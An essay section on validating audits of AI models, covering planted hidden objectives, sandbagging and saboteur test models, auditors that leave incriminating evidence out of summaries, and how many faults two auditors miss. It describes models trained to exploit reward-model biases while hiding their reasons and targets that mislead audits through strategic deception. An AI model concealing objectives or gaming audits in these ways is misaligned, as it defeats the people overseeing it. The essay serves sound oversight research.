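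Asking the auditor to quote the transcript for every claim makes invented findings easy to catch but doesn't expose omissions. A second auditor from another developer that hasn't seen the first one's report should be less likely to hide the same things. People could also catch leniency, whatever its cause, by reading a sample of the transcripts that both auditors passed.

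## Validating the whole audit

Whoever commissions an audit can judge how far to trust its findings by testing the whole process, starting with models with known faults. Error rates for single tasks, such as labelling neurons or reading transcripts, aren't enough, because an audit combines many such tasks and can fail at any of them.

### Planting faults

Natural faults make poor test cases because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the truth about them is often unknown and other influences on the model are hard to rule out. Planted faults largely avoid both problems.

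In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams of people to find it. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that presented these biases as research findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons.

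The researchers used the other five biases to check what they had planted. The model began to exploit these too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so, and it also exploited new biases described in its prompt. It had therefore learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

The teams knew none of this. After a period of open investigation, they had to explain one odd habit (the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself) and list other behaviour with the same cause. A report counted as correct if it traced the habit to biases in reward models and named more than 90% of the 52 biases.

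| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | API only | More than 70, without making it | No |

The times are a poor guide to which method works best. Team 1 was a single researcher who solved the game in 90 minutes, before most colleagues had started work, so the organisers made everyone else Team 2. All three successful teams won by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 sequences of the training text they were given. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents with an ordinary search for text about AI models with worrying behaviour. The game is good evidence that access to training data helps when the data contains an explicit description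 of the fault, but real training data may never contain one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data that December. Two black-box techniques that had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model almost never did so with this replica. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the replica exploited a bias, but nobody repeated the auditing game with it, so it isn't clear whether that feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

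A commissioner could try a newer model on this public target at little cost, but the model may have read about the game during training. A fair test therefore needs a new fault, planted by someone outside the audit.

An audit's validation should also check that each test model actually has the fault planted in it. Before using 13 models from *AuditBench*, Kane and colleagues required each to show its stated fault on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an auditor that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

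### How little a small test proves

If the auditor finds 9 of 10 planted faults, its true recall, the share of such faults it would find in the long run, could still be anywhere from about 55.5% to 99.7% (the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval). An auditor with 55.5% recall would find at least 9 of 10 in about one test in 40, and one with 99.7% recall would miss at least one about as rarely.

For a score of 9 out of 10, the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 71% to 109%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable for small tests of language models and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for the same score is 60% to 98%.

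| Planted faults found | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

These figures apply only if the faults are separate cases. Ten runs on one planted fault measure how reliably the auditor finds that fault, and tests on ten variants of flattery give little evidence about whether it would find a backdoor.

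### Including sound models

An auditor that flags every model as faulty will find every planted fault, so the commissioner should mix in models without the fault and not tell the auditor how many.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used two sandbagging models and three sound ones. The sound models were not allowed to score more than five percentage points below the model they came from on any test in the game, because nobody can reliably tell a real loss of ability from a deliberate one. The team that built the models was allowed to train harmless oddities into the sound ones as distractions. This makes the game fairer, because an auditor could otherwise succeed by accusing any model that seemed unusual.

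Anthropic tested whether its own audits would catch a model that was openly sabotaging the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a lighter version of the usual audit on three saboteurs and, for comparison, two sound models, all variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

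On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly but left them out of its summaries, and its average scores for the other two saboteurs were similar to those for the sound models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anyone who commissions an audit should ask for those transcripts as well as the summary.

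The result also depended on the choice of sound models. Both misbehaved more than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. If the researchers had used that version for comparison, the average scores would have revealed all three saboteurs, and the agent would have seemed much better than it was.

Five models is a very small test. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get all five right one time in 32, and clearing two sound models is compatible with a false-accusation rate as high as 78%. If an auditor clears all of 30 sound models, the rate could still be about 10%. (For samples of this size or larger, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sound models.)

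The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* found that targets can mislead an audit when they try to deceive it.

### Predictions made in advance

A planted-fault test measures how well the auditor performs in general. To test a particular report, the commissioner can ask the auditor to predict how the target will respond to new inputs, and store the predictions before anyone runs those inputs.

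*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) had four Claude models choose from 50 sets of physicians, used the results to forecast the models' choices in all 3,024 sets, and archived the forecasts with a timestamp before any full run. A later full run can then show whether the forecasts were wrong, and nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

A model may predict most of the target's answers correctly with little help from the report. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures the explanation's contribution by having a model predict the target's answer to a new question twice. The first time, the model sees the original question, the target's answer to it and the new question. The second time, it also sees the explanation. If it gets 82% right the first time and 90% the second, the explanation has added 8 percentage points. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026)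 warns that a predictor can do well without using the explanation, which is also a problem with neuron labels.

Published results are mixed on how much explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour do help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for two Qwen models, with five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. If a commissioner has a strong model read an audit report, the report could likewise make that model's predictions worse.

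The commissioner, not the auditor, should choose the new inputs. Half should be cases where the report implies the fault will appear and half where it implies it won't, so that a vague report can't score well by predicting the fault everywhere.

Auditors can also predict how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes making such estimates before release, then comparing them with real use afterward. OpenAI reports that predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that was two to three years old, were surprisingly accurate. Outside auditors could therefore make such predictions without seeing a company's private conversations, though they would need the company's help to check them.

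Good predictions support one report, but they don't show that the auditor would notice a different fault. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found no consistent relationship between nine models' skill at predicting research results and their skill at auditing the same experiments. With only nine related models and six projects, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

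### Changing the claimed cause

If a report explains why the target misbehaves, the commissioner should ask for an experiment that changes only the supposed cause. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 break-in did this and overturned the company's first explanation.

In the auditing game, turning the features for reward-model biases on and off showed that they were responsible for the chocolate in the model's recipes, according to Anthropic. Marks and colleagues also trained versions of the model without the invented documents, and these were much less likely to exploit biases that training hadn't directly rewarded. The first experiment locates a cause inside the finished model. A developer who plans to fix the data also needs the second, which traces the cause back to the data.

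Each experiment needs a control, such as switching off a similar feature that the report doesn't identify as a cause. If the misbehaviour falls by the same amount in both cases, the intervention has probably just disrupted the model.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that each was partly right, and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues suggest three questions that also suit an audit report: did the researchers test random cases as well as favourable ones, did they report their failures, and did they try the method on a random or scrambled model?

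### Repeating the audit

Before bringing in another auditor, the commissioner should run the first one again. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security software, had Claude models search the same code for vulnerabilities five times with the same instructions. Findings that matched the company's own reference list were stable across runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. If two auditors disagree about findings like these, the cause may just be variation between runs.

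A finding that recurs in every run could still be a consistent mistake, so the next step is to repeat the audit with an auditor of different lineage. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with judges from three other model families. These are all recent models, so this wasn't a cross-generation test. The study analysed each pairing of auditor and target separately, because each conversation depends on both models. It also found that the context given to the auditor can affect the results. Two auditors should therefore get identical materials, or the commissioner won't know whether a disagreement comes from the models or the materials.

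Different lineage makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out, as *Audit Without Verification* (2026) acknowledges about its own auditors.

### Estimating what both auditors missed

The overlap between two auditors' lists of findings can roughly indicate how many faults both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 12 in common.

1. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 20 faults, or 60%.
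2. If it finds 60% of faults in general, its 15 are 60% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 15 / 0.6 = 25.

In general, if the auditors find n₁ and n₂ faults and share m of them:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the two auditors found 23 different faults. The total can be estimated with a method ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping, treating each auditor as one round. Chapman's version of the method, which corrects for small numbers, gives (21 × 16 / 13) − 1, or 24.8 faults, with a margin of error of nearly four either way, so about two remain to be found.

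*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as one catch. It also discusses how false findings affect the estimate. If five of the first auditor's 20 faults aren't real and the second auditor didn't report them, the estimate should be 15 × 15 / 12, or about 19. The commissioner should therefore confirm the findings before calculating the estimate, and decide carefully whether two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

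Shared blind spots are more serious because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the target has ten more faults that appear only in Serbian, and both auditors tested it only in English. Their lists and the estimate of 25 stay the same, but the true total is 35. If the auditors' findings had been independent, their lists would have shared only about nine faults instead of 12. The estimate is also too low, though less dramatically, whenever some faults are harder than others for both auditors to find.

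Nothing in the result reveals this error. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, and compared the estimates with a complete record. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after 23 runs were set aside. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The intervals barely widened, but only 19% of them contained the true number.

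A third auditor helps somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends at least three sources because a third is needed to assess whether the first two depend on each other. Faults that all three auditors miss would still go undetected.

Planted faults can help show whether two auditors tend to miss the same faults. If one auditor misses 4 of 20 planted faults and the other misses 8, they should have one or two misses in common by chance. If they have four in common, the overlap estimate for the real faults is probably too low as well. The estimate will be too high when one auditor reads code and the other reads conversations, because they will share few findings. Auditors that have examined the same material usually miss some of the same faults, so the commissioner should treat their estimate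 as a minimum.

### What people should check

People should read the cases the auditor flagged, along with a random sample of the ones it passed, which may show what it missed.

If people read 300 randomly chosen cases that the auditor passed and find no faults, the commissioner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passed cases are faulty. If the auditor passed 100,000 cases, nearly 1,000 could still be faulty.

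Checking a sample can also test whether the auditor reads its evidence correctly. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) had two people each check a language model's analysis of 50 screenshots from reports of software vulnerabilities. They gave 48 analyses full marks. In one of the other two, the model had mistaken a calculator for a program that edits raw data. One clear mistake in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

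People checking the audit should see flagged and passed cases mixed together, and give their own verdict on each before seeing the auditor's. Otherwise a confident explanation could persuade them, as may have happened to some of CriticGPT's reviewers.

Sometimes people can't judge a finding because it concerns a long proof, an unfamiliar language or thousands of neurons, but they may still be able to judge its consequences. If the auditor reports a security flaw, it can demonstrate the flaw on an isolated copy of the system. If it reports an error in a proof, it can supply a counterexample or an argument that a computer can check. If it makes a claim about neurons, people can use the prediction and intervention tests described above.

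If none of this is possible, the commissioner can measure the auditor's precision on planted faults of the same kind and similar difficulty. If 70% of its reports in that test are correct, then 70% is a starting estimate of the probability that the new finding is correct. The true probability may be lower, because real faults may be rarer than planted ones. The report should list the finding as unconfirmed. The right response depends on the consequences of being wrong, and a temporary limit on what the model may do is easier to justify than expensive retraining.

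### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *On model organisms 1* points out that biologists use the term for organisms found in the wild, which they expect to resemble other wild organisms, and distinguishes these from the mutants they engineer to learn what a gene does. A model with a planted fault is closer to a mutant, so it is useful for testing whether an auditor can detect a known change, but less useful for predicting how often the auditor will find faults that nobody planted.

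*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the planting method matters. The researchers trained 61 small models with seven techniques, made 96 more by distillation, and tried four white-box methods on them. How easily these methods exposed the fault varied greatly with the behaviour, the base model and how the training data was produced. Much of this variation remained after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model showed its fault. The fault was often harder to find when they mixed it into the model's normal later training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end. An auditor's recall on ordinary planted faults may therefore overstate how well it would find more realistic ones. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger ones is uncertain.

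Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. Most of the models it tested followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some also leaked their training data. Of 18,584 responses from Qwen versions of *AuditBench*'s document-trained models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional PRISM-4 or its maker, even without a system prompt about it. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. An auditor could find the planted fault in such a model by letting it wander off topic.

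Others disputed the word "fried" in replies to the post. One of *AuditBench*'s creators said they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explained their broken reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results came from Llama models. Another reader thought most of the measured damage was small or expected, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviour was more conspicuous than it should be for a hard test of auditors. Independent researchers added that a tool built to exploit such leaks had raised an auditor's success rate on *AuditBench* to 73%, higher than any tool in the original study.

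Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model specifically to keep its objective secret. Many natural faults come without such training, and some, like the goblins in OpenAI's models, are not hidden.

Planted faults are still worth using despite these objections, because an auditor that misses a conspicuous fault is unlikely to catch a subtle one. But the objections make passing the test weaker evidence than failing it. Whoever commissions the audit can learn more from the test by planting the same fault in several ways and reporting the results for each separately.

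An older model, unlike a new one, also has a record of natural faults that people discovered after its release. The commissioner can withhold that record and see how many of the faults the auditor finds. Unpublished incidents are best for this, since a newer auditor's training data may include reports of the famous ones.
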